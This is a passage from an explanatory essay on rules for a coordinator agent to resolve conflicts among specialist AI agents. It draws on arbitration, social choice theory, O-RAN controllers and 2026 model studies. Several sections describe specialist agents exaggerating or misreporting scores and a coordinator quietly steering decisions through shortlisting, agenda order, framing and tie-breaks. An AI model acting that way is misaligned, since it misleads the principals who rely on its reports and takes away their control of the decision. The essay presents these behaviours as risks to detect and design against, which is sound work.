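Some disputes are about a number, such as how many hours of extra testing to order. Suppose the cost specialist's mandate really calls for 30 hours and the security specialist's for 50. A coordinator that takes the midpoint will order 40. If the security specialist claims to need 70, the midpoint rises to the 50 it needs, and if it claims 80, the midpoint rises to 55, which is more than it needs. Once the cost specialist learns to answer the claim of 70 by claiming 10, the midpoint returns to 40, and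 neither report helps the coordinator judge how much testing is needed.

Labour arbitrators have an alternative to conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can impose any settlement (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024, *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*). Under final-offer arbitration, each party submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. If the coordinator thinks 42 hours is about right and picks the closer offer, an honest offer of 50 beats an offer of 30, but an inflated offer of 80 loses to it.

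The incentive to exaggerate shrinks but does not vanish. In a standard model that goes back to the economist Henry Farber's work around 1980, neither party knows exactly what the arbitrator considers fair. A more extreme offer is worth more if it wins but is less likely to win. If one side wants the number as low as possible and the other wants it as high as possible, and both care only about the average result, their offers end up

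1/f(m)

apart, where m is the median of what they think the arbitrator may consider fair and f(m) is the probability density at that point. If they expect a figure around 40 hours, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, they will offer about 35 and 45. With a standard deviation of 8, they will offer about 30 and 50. A coordinator that works from a published standard is easier to predict and should therefore receive more moderate offers.

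Laboratory experiments have not shown that final-offer arbitration encourages settlements too, though many people expected it to because each party risks losing everything it asked for. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) found that people failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration. For a fair comparison, they drew the arbitrator's idea of a fair award from the same distribution in both systems, as the 1992 journal version explains. The way participants learned about the arbitrator leaves room for other explanations, but Dorobiala and colleagues report that a line of experiments has found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration.

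Ashenfelter and colleagues also found fewer disputes when disputes cost more and when the arbitrator's award was harder to predict. The second result counts against the advice to publish a standard. A published standard should moderate the offers, but it may give the parties less reason to avoid a ruling. For a company, more rulings are probably acceptable in exchange for more honest offers, since a coordinator's ruling costs little.

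A more serious limit of final-offer arbitration is that the arbitrator needs its own view of the right answer to decide which offer is closer. If the question is how many hours it takes to find most faults of a given kind, past test results can supply that view. If the question is how much safety is worth in lost sales, the view has to come from the company's priorities, or the coordinator will apply its own. The method can also exclude the best option. If sales offers two weeks and security offers eight, the coordinator cannot choose option D, even though it may be better than both.

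### How well AI models judge what they hear

Anthropic tested whether its models could detect an unreliable source. In each episode, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, but one also lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had reported. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

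If only the security agent can see the test results, no other report to the coordinator will contradict a false one. Giving a second specialist access to the same records makes lies detectable, although a capable model still has to notice them.

The opposite danger is ignoring a source that is right. Anthropic tested groups of four on decisions that included hiring and investment. With most models, the groups usually chose the wrong option, which their shared facts supported. Anthropic notes that human groups make the same mistake, either because people never mention what only they know or because they stop pressing it once the others seem to agree.

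Making a model more sceptical would therefore help with one problem and worsen the other. Anthropic points to courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. A coordinator can similarly judge a claim by what supports it, regardless of how many specialists repeat it.

A single agent with all the facts did much better, which suggests that specialists should send their facts to the coordinator in full instead of discussing them and voting. But the single agent had an easier task than a coordinator, because all its facts were true and nobody was trying to influence it.

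### Scoring evidence instead of confidence

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a program that judges conflicting claims without considering how sure an agent says it is. The program, called the Conflict Resolution Tracer, sits between a group of agents and their shared memory and contains no language model. When a new claim contradicts a stored one, it gives each claim a score of

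Ψ = (R + C + T)/3

where R measures how recent the claim is, C how strong its verified evidence is, and T how often the agent has been right in that field. All three run from 0 to 1. An agent with no record in a field starts with a T of 0.5, even if it has been reliable in another field. The program stores an agent's stated confidence but never uses it.

C depends on a weight for the type of evidence, multiplied by the evidence's relevance. A database record has a weight of 0.90, the output of a software tool 0.85, a reference to a document 0.75 and an agent's unsupported assertion 0.30. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the program keeps both claims.

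Suppose the security agent reports that criminals are already using a certain attack and cites a database record, while the sales agent denies it without evidence. If the claims are equally recent and relevant and the agents have equally good track records, security's score is higher by (0.90 − 0.30)/3, or 0.20, and its claim wins. If security had cited the output of a scanning tool and sales had cited a document, the gap would be only about 0.03, and the program would leave the question open.

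Jlassi and colleagues compared the tracer with a simple system that always replaces an earlier claim with the latest one. They tested both on rumours from social media, questions answered from web sources, and artificial data made for the purpose.

| Test | Correct when it decides: latest claim | Correct when it decides: tracer | Cases decided: latest claim | Cases decided: tracer |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: |
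| Rumours | 16.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Web questions | 38.4% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 20.6% |
| Artificial data | 58.8% | 69.2% | 96.6% | 57.7% |

When the tracer reached a decision, it was right more often than the simple system, but the gain was statistically significant only on the artificial data. It also decided far fewer cases. When every undecided case is counted as an error, the tracer got 39.9% of the artificial cases right, compared with 56.8% for the simple system.

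Its clearest benefit was fewer decisions in favour of a wrong claim when the right one was available. Such mistakes fell from 12.2% to 3.9% of decisions on the web questions, and from 23.3% to 12.7% on the artificial data. A coordinator should accept that trade when a wrong fact could lead to an unsafe release and someone has time to investigate. The trade makes less sense when any answer is better than a delay.

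The low accuracy on rumours shows that a careful scoring rule can't make up for a poor reading of the evidence. The researchers used a word list to judge whether a post supported a rumour, and they blame this step for much of the weakness. The values for each type of evidence are also crude, since a badly kept database counts as much as a good one. An agent with valid credentials can still mislabel the evidence it submits.

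The order of submissions can also affect the outcome. Jlassi and colleagues got an identical final record in every run when they replayed claims one at a time, but when agents submitted the same claims at once, the claim that ended up active could vary between runs. A coordinator can avoid this by collecting all the submissions before comparing any.

A system like this could help to settle factual claims, such as whether an attack is in use, how long repairs will take or what the company has said about its priorities. It cannot settle which goal should come first, because no database record or history of accurate forecasts can show that fewer faults are worth six more weeks without revenue.

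### A template for submissions

The company could require each specialist to complete the same form. The invented entries below show how the security specialist might fill it in after cost and budget checks have left options B, C and D open.

| Part of the form | Security's entry | What the coordinator or its software does |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Options | Prefers C, then D, then B | Confirms that security submitted at least one option before seeing the others' |
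| Facts, each with a source | Most faults found so far are in the new payment feature; test report attached | Opens the report and checks that it supports the claim |
| Facts that others may not have | A customer reported an attempted break-in last week | Reads the entry in full, even if no other specialist mentions it |
| Forecast for each option | Serious faults remaining at release: nine under B, four under D, none under C | Compares the forecast with test data and with security's past forecasts |
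| Evidence against its preference | Attackers would need a stolen password to use most of the faults | Looks for anything important that security knew but left out |
| What would change its mind | An outside test that finds fewer than three faults under D | Orders the test if the result could change the ruling |

The form has no space for confidence, urgency or an overall score. The coordinator calculates the score from the forecast on a scale set by the company, such as 100 points minus five for each serious fault. That scale gives B 55 points, D 80 and C 100, the same scores as before. To push B down to 15, as in the earlier example, security would have to forecast 17 serious faults instead of nine. Testers can compare that forecast with the faults they find later. If it was far too high, the coordinator can give less weight to security's next forecast.

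After checking the forms, the coordinator should show each specialist the others' evidence and allow one reply. This keeps the initial proposals independent but gives each side a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case. If the evidence doesn't settle a factual question, the coordinator can work out how it would rule under each answer. A dispute over whether repairs will take nine days or eleven can stay open if both fit within the two-week delay. If the answer would change the release date, the coordinator should get more evidence before it rules, or tell the company which fact is still uncertain.

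## Choosing the rule that decides

Once the coordinator has checked the specialists' reports, it needs a rule for turning them into a decision. The table applies several common rules to the three original options, assuming honest scores and, for now, no vetoes.

| Rule | A: ship now | B: two weeks | C: eight weeks | Selects |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| Security ranked first | 10 | 55 | 100 | C |
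| Equal sum | 170 | 165 | 155 | A |
| Equal sum, cost scored from 0 to 10 | 116 | 120 | 119 | B |
| Sum with security counted twice | 180 | 220 | 255 | C |
| Majority vote (head-to-head wins) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Worst-off mandate first (lowest score) | 10 | 50 | 15 | B |
| Nash product, fallback scores of zero | 60,000 | 165,000 | 60,000 | B |
| Nash product, fallback scores of 0, 50 and 30 | excluded | 6,000 | 7,500 | C |

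The same opinions can lead to any of the three dates, depending on the rule. A coordinator free to choose its rule could settle on a date first and then find a respectable rule that selects it. The company should set the rule before anyone scores the options, and base it on the company's authorised priorities.

### An authorised ranking

Suppose the company has ranked its mandates: security, then sales, then cost. The coordinator compares two options on security and looks at sales only if security is tied. Option x beats option y if

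sₖ(x) > sₖ(y)

where sₖ is the score from the highest-ranked mandate on which the two options differ. Nobody has to decide how many points of sales a point of security is worth.

The weakness is that exact ties are rare, so the lower mandates almost never count. If security ranked first, C would beat B with a security score of 56 to 55, even if choosing C lost the company every customer.

The coordinator could soften this with a tolerance, keeping every option within 20 points of the best security score and letting sales choose among them. Option D, the two-week delay with the riskiest feature switched off, scores 55 for sales, 80 for security and 45 for cost. C and D would both pass, and sales would choose D.

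The coordinator should measure the tolerance from the best available score rather than apply it pair by pair. For example, three options could have security scores of 100, 85 and 70 and sales scores of 10, 20 and 30. Compared in pairs, the second beats the first on sales, the third beats the second on sales, and the first beats the third on security, so no option wins.

### Hard limits

A hard limit sets a minimum score Lᵢ for a mandate. The coordinator may consider only options for which

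sᵢ(x) ≥ Lᵢ for every mandate i that has a limit.

A minimum of 50 for security would exclude A, however much revenue it was expected to bring in. Minimums suit obligations that the company does not want to trade away, such as legal duties.

Limits rarely settle the choice on their own, because several options may pass and the coordinator then needs a second rule. Like vetoes, limits can also exclude every option. Minimums of 50 for sales, 60 for security and 50 for cost would rule out all four options, including D.

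A limit also lets a single point decide the outcome. If the minimum score is 50, an option that scores 49 is rejected while one that scores 50 may win. The specialist's estimate is unlikely to be that accurate, so estimates close to a limit deserve the most checking.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum adds up the scores after multiplying each by a weight:

W(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + w₃s₃(x)

The weights set how scores on different mandates trade off. If security has twice the weight of sales, 10 points of security count as much as 20 points of sales. A large gain on a lower-weighted mandate can therefore outweigh a small loss on a higher-weighted one, which a strict ranking never allows.

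The result can depend heavily on the weights. If sales and cost each have a weight of 1, A wins when security's weight is below about 1.11, C wins when it is above about 1.22, and B wins in between. A company that is unsure of its weights by 10% could end up shipping either now or in eight weeks on the same evidence, so the coordinator should report the range of weights over which its choice holds.

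Equal weights are not neutral either, because a goal's influence then depends on how many agents the company has assigned to it. Suppose the company adds a privacy specialist whose scores match the security specialist's. The equal sum now counts those scores twice and selects C, although none of the existing agents' scores have changed.

Scoring on different scales causes a similar problem. If the cost specialist scores from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, its scores become 6, 5 and 4, and B overtakes A. Automatic rescaling does not solve this. A common method gives each specialist's worst option 0 and its best option 100. The totals for A, B and C become 200, 153 and 100, so A leads by 47 points instead of five, because the method makes cost's 20-point spread count as much as security's 90-point spread.

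Expressing the weights in real units is safer. The security scale introduced earlier deducts five points for each serious fault. If a point of sales stands for $100,000 of revenue, equal weights imply that the company would give up $500,000 to avoid one serious fault. That figure is much easier for managers to judge than a weight.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's valuation of its options must be a weighted sum of the parties' valuations if three assumptions hold. First, each party judges risky options by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Second, whoever decides for the group does the same. Third, if every party prefers one option to another, so does the group, and if every party is indifferent between them, the group is too.

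Applied to specialist agents, each assumption can fail.

The scores may not measure expected utility. On the security scale, no faults score 100, ten score 50 and twenty score 0, so a release certain to have ten faults has the same expected score as one with an even chance of none or twenty. A company that dreads twenty faults would prefer the certain ten, and it should change the scale before adding up any scores.

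The second assumption rules out considering how fairly a decision is made. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin between two people with equal claims can be fairer than simply picking one, even if the expected total is the same. His objection matters if the specialists act for different people, but much less for the release, because a sales mandate, unlike a person, isn't owed a chance to win.

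The third assumption requires the mandates to cover everything the company cares about. If no mandate covers staff workload, all three specialists could be indifferent between two plans when the company is not, because one of the plans keeps the engineers at work through the holidays.

Agreement can also rest on contradictory beliefs. Sales might favour publishing an outside test because it expects a clean result that will reassure customers, while Security expects a bad result that will force a delay and favours publishing for that reason. At least one of these expectations is wrong, so the agreement is a poor reason to publish. This is another reason to settle the facts before combining the scores.

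None of these objections rules out a weighted sum, but they show what a company has to check before using one. The proof also does not determine the weights, so someone with authority still has to set them.

### Majority vote and Arrow's theorem

Under majority vote, x beats y if x scores higher on more mandates than y does. The rule uses only rankings, so changing the cost agent's scale has no effect. It selects A, which scores highest on both sales and cost. But the vote gives equal weight to A's ten-point lead over B on cost and B's 45-point lead over A on security.

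Mandates, unlike citizens, have no claim to an equal vote, because the number of specialists on each side only reflects how the company divided up the work. The extra privacy specialist, for example, would turn A's two-to-one win over B into a tie.

Majority voting makes more sense for questions of fact. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, which can remove most of that gain.

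Votes can also go round in circles. Suppose the specialists revise their rankings:

- Sales prefers A, then B, then C.
- Security prefers C, then A, then B, because it fears that rushed repairs would add new faults.
- Cost prefers B, then C, then A, because repairs after release are expensive.

Two of the three now prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the coordinator compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, it ends up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. The coordinator could get any of the three dates by choosing the order of the votes.

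The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based only on rankings avoids such problems in every case. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule must produce a consistent group ranking whatever the parties' own rankings are. It then cannot satisfy all of these conditions:

- If every party prefers x to y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the parties rank those two.
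- No single party always gets its way.

Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle for a company than for an electorate. A company that ranks security first has made security a dictator in Arrow's sense, but deliberately and without taking away anyone's vote. The company may also know that some rankings won't occur. If each of three specialists ranks dates lower the further they are from its first choice, as in the original case, majority votes can't form a cycle.

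The coordinator can also avoid Arrow's result by using scores as well as rankings, but only if scores from different specialists are comparable. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds if each party's scores have their own unit and zero point. A weighted sum needs comparable units, so that a gain of ten points for sales can be weighed against a loss of ten for security. But it doesn't need a common zero, because adding 45 to every security score raises every option's total by the same amount.

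### The worst-off mandate first

Another rule selects the option whose lowest score is highest, that is, the x that maximises

min(s₁(x), s₂(x), s₃(x))

It selects B, whose lowest score is 50, compared with 10 for A and 15 for C. The idea is best known from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that society's basic institutions should work to the greatest benefit of its worst-off members. His reasons concern people, so they do not carry over directly to agents' mandates. The rule appeals to a company because it keeps any one goal from collapsing for the sake of the others.

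The rule works only if a given score means an equally bad result for every mandate. If security added 45 to all its scores, the options' lowest scores would be 55, 50 and 15, and A would win. If cost used a scale of 0 to 10, its score would be the lowest for every option, so cost alone would decide and A would win again.

Even with comparable scores, the rule can forgo large gains. It ranks B above D because D scores 45 on cost and B scores 50, although D scores 25 points higher on security. The rule works best where the company has defined a score such as 50 as "just acceptable" for every mandate and mainly wants to avoid falling below it.

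### The Nash bargaining product

The Nash product measures how much each party gains compared with the fallback. If dᵢ is the fallback's score for mandate i, the rule selects the option with the highest value of

(s₁(x) − d₁)(s₂(x) − d₂)(s₃(x) − d₃)

among options that leave no mandate worse off than the fallback.

In 1950 John Nash proved that, for two bargainers, this is the only solution that meets four conditions. No other available outcome is better for both. Parties in identical positions gain equally. Changing the unit or zero of one party's scale doesn't change the outcome, and neither does removing an option that would not have been chosen. The proof assumes that the parties can also agree on lotteries between outcomes, but a company may not want to choose a release date by lottery.

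The product doesn't require comparable scales. Scoring cost from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100 divides every product by ten and leaves B the winner. Sen's result doesn't apply to this rule because every comparison between two options also involves a third, the fallback.

That makes the fallback very powerful. With fallback scores of zero, B wins easily. Now suppose that without a ruling the company would stop selling the old version but leave it running for existing customers, and that this scores 0 for sales, 50 for security and 30 for cost. A drops out because it is worse for security than the fallback. The products for B and C are

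- B: (60 − 0)(55 − 50)(50 − 30) = 6,000
- C: (15 − 0)(100 − 50)(40 − 30) = 7,500

C wins, although the scores for A, B and C have not changed. If the fallback is to keep the old version on sale, with scores of 5, 70 and 30, A and B both drop out and C wins as the only option left.

This can be reasonable between independent companies, because a party that does well without a deal can walk away, and a settlement that ignored that might not last. Specialists working for one company cannot walk away, so the security agent should not normally get a later date because it has a good fallback. If the coordinator also describes the fallback, it can influence the decision without changing any weights. The product can also reward misreporting, as the earlier example of the exaggerating security agent showed.

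### How mobile networks settle the same conflict

Mobile network engineers face a version of this problem. The radio access network consists of the masts and other equipment that connect phones to the rest of the network. Under an industry design called Open RAN, or O-RAN, an operator can run control applications, called xApps, from different suppliers on one controller. Each xApp has its own goal. One that saves energy may request lower transmission power for a mast, while one that keeps calls connected as phones move between cells requests higher power. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) defines a direct conflict as several xApps requesting incompatible values for the same setting. Most xApps are not language models, but their controller has much the same job as a coordinator.

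Some controllers use a ranking. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) proposes detecting conflicts, then accepting one xApp's value and rejecting the others. In a simulation, this significantly improved network performance but slightly reduced reliability.

*Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2023) describes a controller that looks for a compromise value instead. The controller collects each xApp's predicted performance at each candidate value and converts it to a scale from 0 to 10. It then maximises the product of the scores if the xApps have equal priority, or a weighted sum if the operator has set weights. Zero on the scale is the lowest value in the controller's database, which therefore acts as the fallback.

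An authorisation should state the rule's formula, because the names of these rules are unreliable. The 2023 paper calls its weighted sum a modified "Eisenberg-Galle" solution, but that name normally refers to a rule that adds logarithms. A later paper by the same researchers describes the method with that label as egalitarian.

In a follow-up, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, gave each xApp a minimum level of service. Their new rule minimises

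1,000 × Σ wᵢdᵢ − (Σ sᵢ)²

where dᵢ is now the amount by which xApp i falls short of its minimum, and sᵢ is 1 if it reaches the minimum and 0 if it doesn't. In one example, two xApps wanted values of 18 and 25 for a shared setting. The product rule chose about 23, which satisfied only the first. The new rule chose about 27, which satisfied both.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because 27 lies beyond both preferred values. If each xApp does steadily worse as the setting moves away from its preferred value, 25 would have been better for both, and it also met both minimums. The formula ignores any performance above the minimum, so it scores 25 and 27 the same. The study also compares the rules by how many xApps reach their minimum, which is what the new rule was designed to achieve.

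The follow-up replaces the scale from 0 to 10 with z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average. Z-scores can be negative, and this can mislead the product rule because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. Scores of −2, −2 and 3 give a product of 12, for example, and beat scores of 1, 1 and 2, which give 2. In an example with three xApps that wanted 0, 20 and −45, the product rule chose about −45, which satisfied only the third, possibly because of negative scores.

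Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *xTRUCE*, combine hard limits with a ranking, in a controller designed for xApps that run on language models. The xApps can submit targets but cannot change the network themselves. The controller considers only actions that respect physical limits and the operator's rules. Among those, it minimises the shortfall on the operator's first priority, then the shortfall on the second without worsening the first, and so on. For targets of equal priority, it minimises

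Σ βᵢξᵢ²

where ξᵢ is the shortfall on target i and βᵢ its weight. Squaring the shortfalls spreads them out. With equal weights, two shortfalls of 1 add up to 2, while a single shortfall of 2 counts as 4.

In a simulation, protected users had a target of 3 megabits per second, and the researchers raised the target for other users from 1.5 to 24. Ranking the 3-megabit target first kept the protected users' shortfall near zero. When all targets had the same priority, that shortfall rose to about 0.1. Equal priority reduced the other users' shortfall, which reached 21.7 under the ranking, by at most 0.7. The ranking did what the operator wanted and barely affected other users, but its benefit was also small, perhaps because a hard limit already guaranteed protected users 2 megabits per second.

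The hard limits made a larger difference. A simpler method scaled the xApps' requests down to fit the physical limits without accounting for the service guarantee. It left at least one protected user below the guaranteed rate in 65% to 92% of time periods, while the full controller never did. A coordinator likewise has to check the combined decision against every limit, because trimming each request separately is not enough.

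The controller also needs a safe fallback. On real radio equipment, it missed its 0.1-second deadline in 10.7% of 540 cycles. When it missed the deadline, it used an action it had already checked against the limits.

Some conflicts may not be worth a ruling. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated a controller that weighs the expected benefit of intervening against the cost. It intervened in 19.8% of conflicts, postponed a decision in 66.8% and tolerated the rest. Each intervention brought an average net gain of 0.132, compared with 0.034 for a controller that always intervened. But averaged over all conflicts, the selective controller gained only 0.027, less than the controller that always intervened. Intervening whenever the estimated benefit exceeded the cost gained 0.047, so by its own measure the selective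 controller intervened too rarely. All these figures depend on the model's own estimates of costs and benefits.

### Can a language model apply a ranking?

The network controllers apply their rules with ordinary code. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this is more reliable than explaining a company's ranking to the coordinating model and letting the model decide which agent's goal takes priority.

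*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on requests from several users with authority levels from 1 to 10. In one example, a chief executive wants to halt development of a new model and an engineer wants to continue. When requests conflicted, the models had to follow the user with higher authority, and then carry out the requests correctly.

| Model | Accuracy, compatible requests | Accuracy, conflicting requests |
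| :- | :-: | :-: |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

The conflict may explain only part of these drops. In a control test with four other models, Yang and colleagues presented the top-ranked users' requests without the conflicting ones. Two weaker models improved by 5.8 and 11.0 percentage points, GPT-5.2 barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. The last two seem to have had more trouble carrying out the requests than choosing between them.

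In another test, the instructions said that authority depended on who owned the task, not on seniority, and the user with the most junior title had the highest authority. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 70.3% to 63.6%. It seems to have relied partly on its own assumption that senior people outrank junior ones. A coordinator could make the same mistake by giving too much weight to a specialist called "chief security officer".

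More parties make the task harder. *ORG-AGENT* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same tests with groups of up to 20 users. When GPT-4o-mini, an old model, chose which requests to accept, its score fell by 1.75 points for each additional user. It fell by only 0.35 points when a program split the task into steps, ordered them and tracked the intermediate results.

More levels of authority also cause errors. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled instructions with up to 12 levels and told models to follow the one with the lower number in any conflict. Even GPT-5.4 passed only about 40% of the tasks, and results got worse as the number of levels grew. One mistake failed the whole task, so a model that handled each of six winning instructions correctly 86% of the time, independently, would also pass only about 40%. Newer models may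 do better. It is more worrying that changing only the format of the labels lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

The order of the instructions can matter too. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models. When one message contained two conflicting instructions and no declared priority, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either instruction followed the first. Stating a priority helped the larger models most. The smallest Qwen models followed it about half the time, while a model with 27 billion parameters followed it about 94% of the time. No model followed even a two-level ranking reliably enough to meet a 95% standard.

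Once the company has approved a ranking, software can apply it without any of these errors. The coordinating model can still make judgements, such as which mandate an unusual request falls under. It should pass its answer as data to the software, which then does the comparison.

### Matching the rule to what the company has authorised

For the release, suppose the company keeps its ban on known serious faults, which removes A, and uses weights to decide between the remaining options. With equal weights, B scores 165, C 155 and D 180, so D wins. If sales and cost each have a weight of 1, D stays ahead for any security weight between 0.4 and 2.25. This range is far wider than the one in which B won among the original options, so finding a better option has made the exact weights much less important.

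Authorising a different rule could still change the result. Majority vote and the worst-off rule would both select B, and ranking security first without a tolerance would select C.

| What the principal has authorised | Suitable rule | What to check first |
| :- | :- | :- |
| An order of mandates, or of the actual items in dispute | Ranking, applied by software | Should a tiny gain on the first mandate outweigh any loss on the others? If not, add a tolerance |
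| Minimums that nobody may trade away | Hard limits, followed by another rule | Does at least one option, including the fallback, meet all the limits? |
| Rates of exchange between goals | Weighted sum | Do the rates make sense in real units, and over what range of weights does the winner stay the same? |
| An equal say for each specialist on a factual question | Majority vote | Are the specialists' errors independent? |
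| Protection for every mandate against a very bad result | Worst-off mandate first | Does the same score mean an equally bad result for each mandate? |
| A fair division of gains over a stated fallback | Nash product | Did the principal choose the fallback, and should a strong fallback give a mandate more influence? |
| Goals with no order, limits or rates of exchange | None of these | Which priority does the principal need to supply? |

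## Keeping the coordinator's own priorities out

Even when the company has authorised a rule and software applies it without error, the coordinator controls much of the rule's input. It decides what the dispute is about, which options to compare and how to present the specialists' reports. A coordinator that leans towards caution, or towards speed, can change the release date at any of these steps without stating a preference. A trained model can have such a leaning without intending to affect the outcome or planning to deceive anyone.

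### Where a preference can enter

| Step | How it could change the release date |
| :- | :- |
| Classifying the dispute | Treating it as a disagreement about facts and ordering more tests, which delays the release |
| Shortlisting | Leaving out an option that would have won |
| Ordering votes | Choosing which two options the specialists compare first |
| Summarising | Reporting the number of faults but not that attackers would need a stolen password to use most of them |
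| Choosing the measure | Counting only spending before release, which makes shipping now look cheap |
| Breaking ties | Favouring the earlier date, or the safer one |
| Wording the record | Adding "once security is satisfied" to a ruling, which gives security a new veto |

Changing the scale of a score or the description of the fallback, as in the earlier examples, would also belong on this list.

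A coordinator can change the outcome just by choosing the shortlist, and anyone who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake. Under the Nash product with fallback scores of zero, option B (the two-week delay) wins with 165,000, while A (ship now) and C (the eight-week delay) have 60,000 each. Suppose the coordinator leaves B off the shortlist because two weeks is too short for a full audit. A and C are then tied, so the date depends on the tie-break rule. If ties go to the earlier date, the company ships at once, and if they go to the safer option, it waits eight weeks.

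The company can fix the tie-break in advance, but that won't restore B. The company should let the coordinator remove an option only if it breaks a hard limit, or if another option is at least as good for every mandate and better for at least one. B would stay under that rule, because it beats A on security and C on both sales and cost.

The classification of a dispute is harder to control because it happens before anyone applies a rule. If the company asked for a release "soon", the coordinator could treat the dispute as an unclear instruction and decide that "soon" means two weeks. It would then have settled a conflict between goals by treating it as a question of interpretation. A simple precaution is to let any specialist challenge the classification before the coordinator acts on it.

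### Control over the agenda

Political scientists use "agenda power" to mean control over which options people vote on and in what order. In the three-way voting cycle described earlier, whoever sets the order determines which option wins.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 how far this power can extend when options differ in several respects, such as date, budget and features. Suppose each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal, and every option would lose a majority vote to some other option. A series of majority votes can then lead from any starting point to any other option, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

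Votes on dividing a resource can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose each of the three specialists has four days on a test server and votes for any proposal that gives it more days than it has now.

| Stage | Sales | Security | Cost | Votes in favour |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: | :- |
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| First proposal | 6 | 6 | 0 | Sales and security |
| Second proposal | 0 | 7 | 5 | Security and cost |
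| Third proposal | 1 | 0 | 11 | Sales and cost |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and the cost specialist ends up with 11 of the 12 days. A coordinator that favoured cost could get this result just by writing the proposals and stopping after the third. This works only if the specialists do not look ahead, since the security specialist would be wise to reject the first proposal if it foresaw the third. The coordinator also has to know what each specialist wants, which it can learn from their submissions. A weighted sum avoids the problem because each option's total is the same whatever order the options are considered in.

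Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that a single vote can also give power to whoever writes the proposal. Suppose the coordinator sends a manager one proposal for extra testing, which the manager can only accept or reject. The manager would ideally order 40 hours, and dislikes a surplus as much as a shortage of the same size. If rejecting the proposal means only 10 hours of testing, the manager will accept anything up to 70, because 70 is no further from 40 than 10 is. The most the coordinator can get is

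2m − q

where m is the manager's ideal and q is the number of hours after a rejection, assuming q is below m. If q were 30 instead of 10, the limit would fall from 70 hours to 50.

If the manager can only accept or reject the coordinator's proposal, a coordinator that wants more testing gains from a bad fallback, or from making the fallback sound bad. The manager can avoid this by asking for several options or by changing the proposed amount of testing.

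### Choices that models make without announcing them

Language models often settle conflicts without mentioning them, even when nobody has given them a reason to hide anything. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave models two opposing roles of equal rank and no rule for choosing between them. In one prompt, the model was both a buyer seeking the lowest price and a seller seeking the highest.

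The study covered eight pairs of roles and five small or mid-sized models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair had 20 tasks, ten chosen to suit each role. The researchers presented the roles in both orders, combined them in three ways and collected three answers to every prompt. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, labelled each answer by whether it mentioned a conflict, how it handled the conflict and which role it favoured.

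When Lee and colleagues asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of their answers, calling the roles incompatible in 33% and mentioning a tension in another 63%. In ordinary tasks, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on horse races, they raised it in only 50%, calling the roles incompatible in 7% and mentioning a tension in 43%. The models could evidently recognise the conflict but often did not report it. The gap was largest with Llama, while Gemini was the most likely to mention the conflict without being asked.

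The models took one side in 45% of the task answers, offered a compromise in 30% and gave a separate answer for each role in 23%. They declined to answer or asked which role to follow in only 2%, although asking would often be the best response from a coordinator with no authorised priority.

Across all pairs, 52% of the one-sided answers favoured the role that the researchers had labelled A, and 48% favoured the one labelled B. But there were clear leanings within pairs. For example, the share of answers that took the buyer's side was 34 percentage points higher than the share that took the seller's.

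Compromises could also favour one role. DeepSeek rated each one on a scale from −2 (entirely role A) to +2 (entirely role B), and 35% were not at the midpoint.

| Role A | Role B | Centred | Leaned to A | Leaned to B |
| :- | :- | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| Helpful | Cautious | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| Exact figures | Plain language | 53% | 2% | 45% |
| Buyer | Seller | 30% | 62% | 7% |
| Affirming | Challenging | 72% | 17% | 11% |
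| Risk-seeking | Risk-averse | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Conservative | Progressive | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| Duty-based ethics | Utilitarian ethics | 46% | 22% | 32% |
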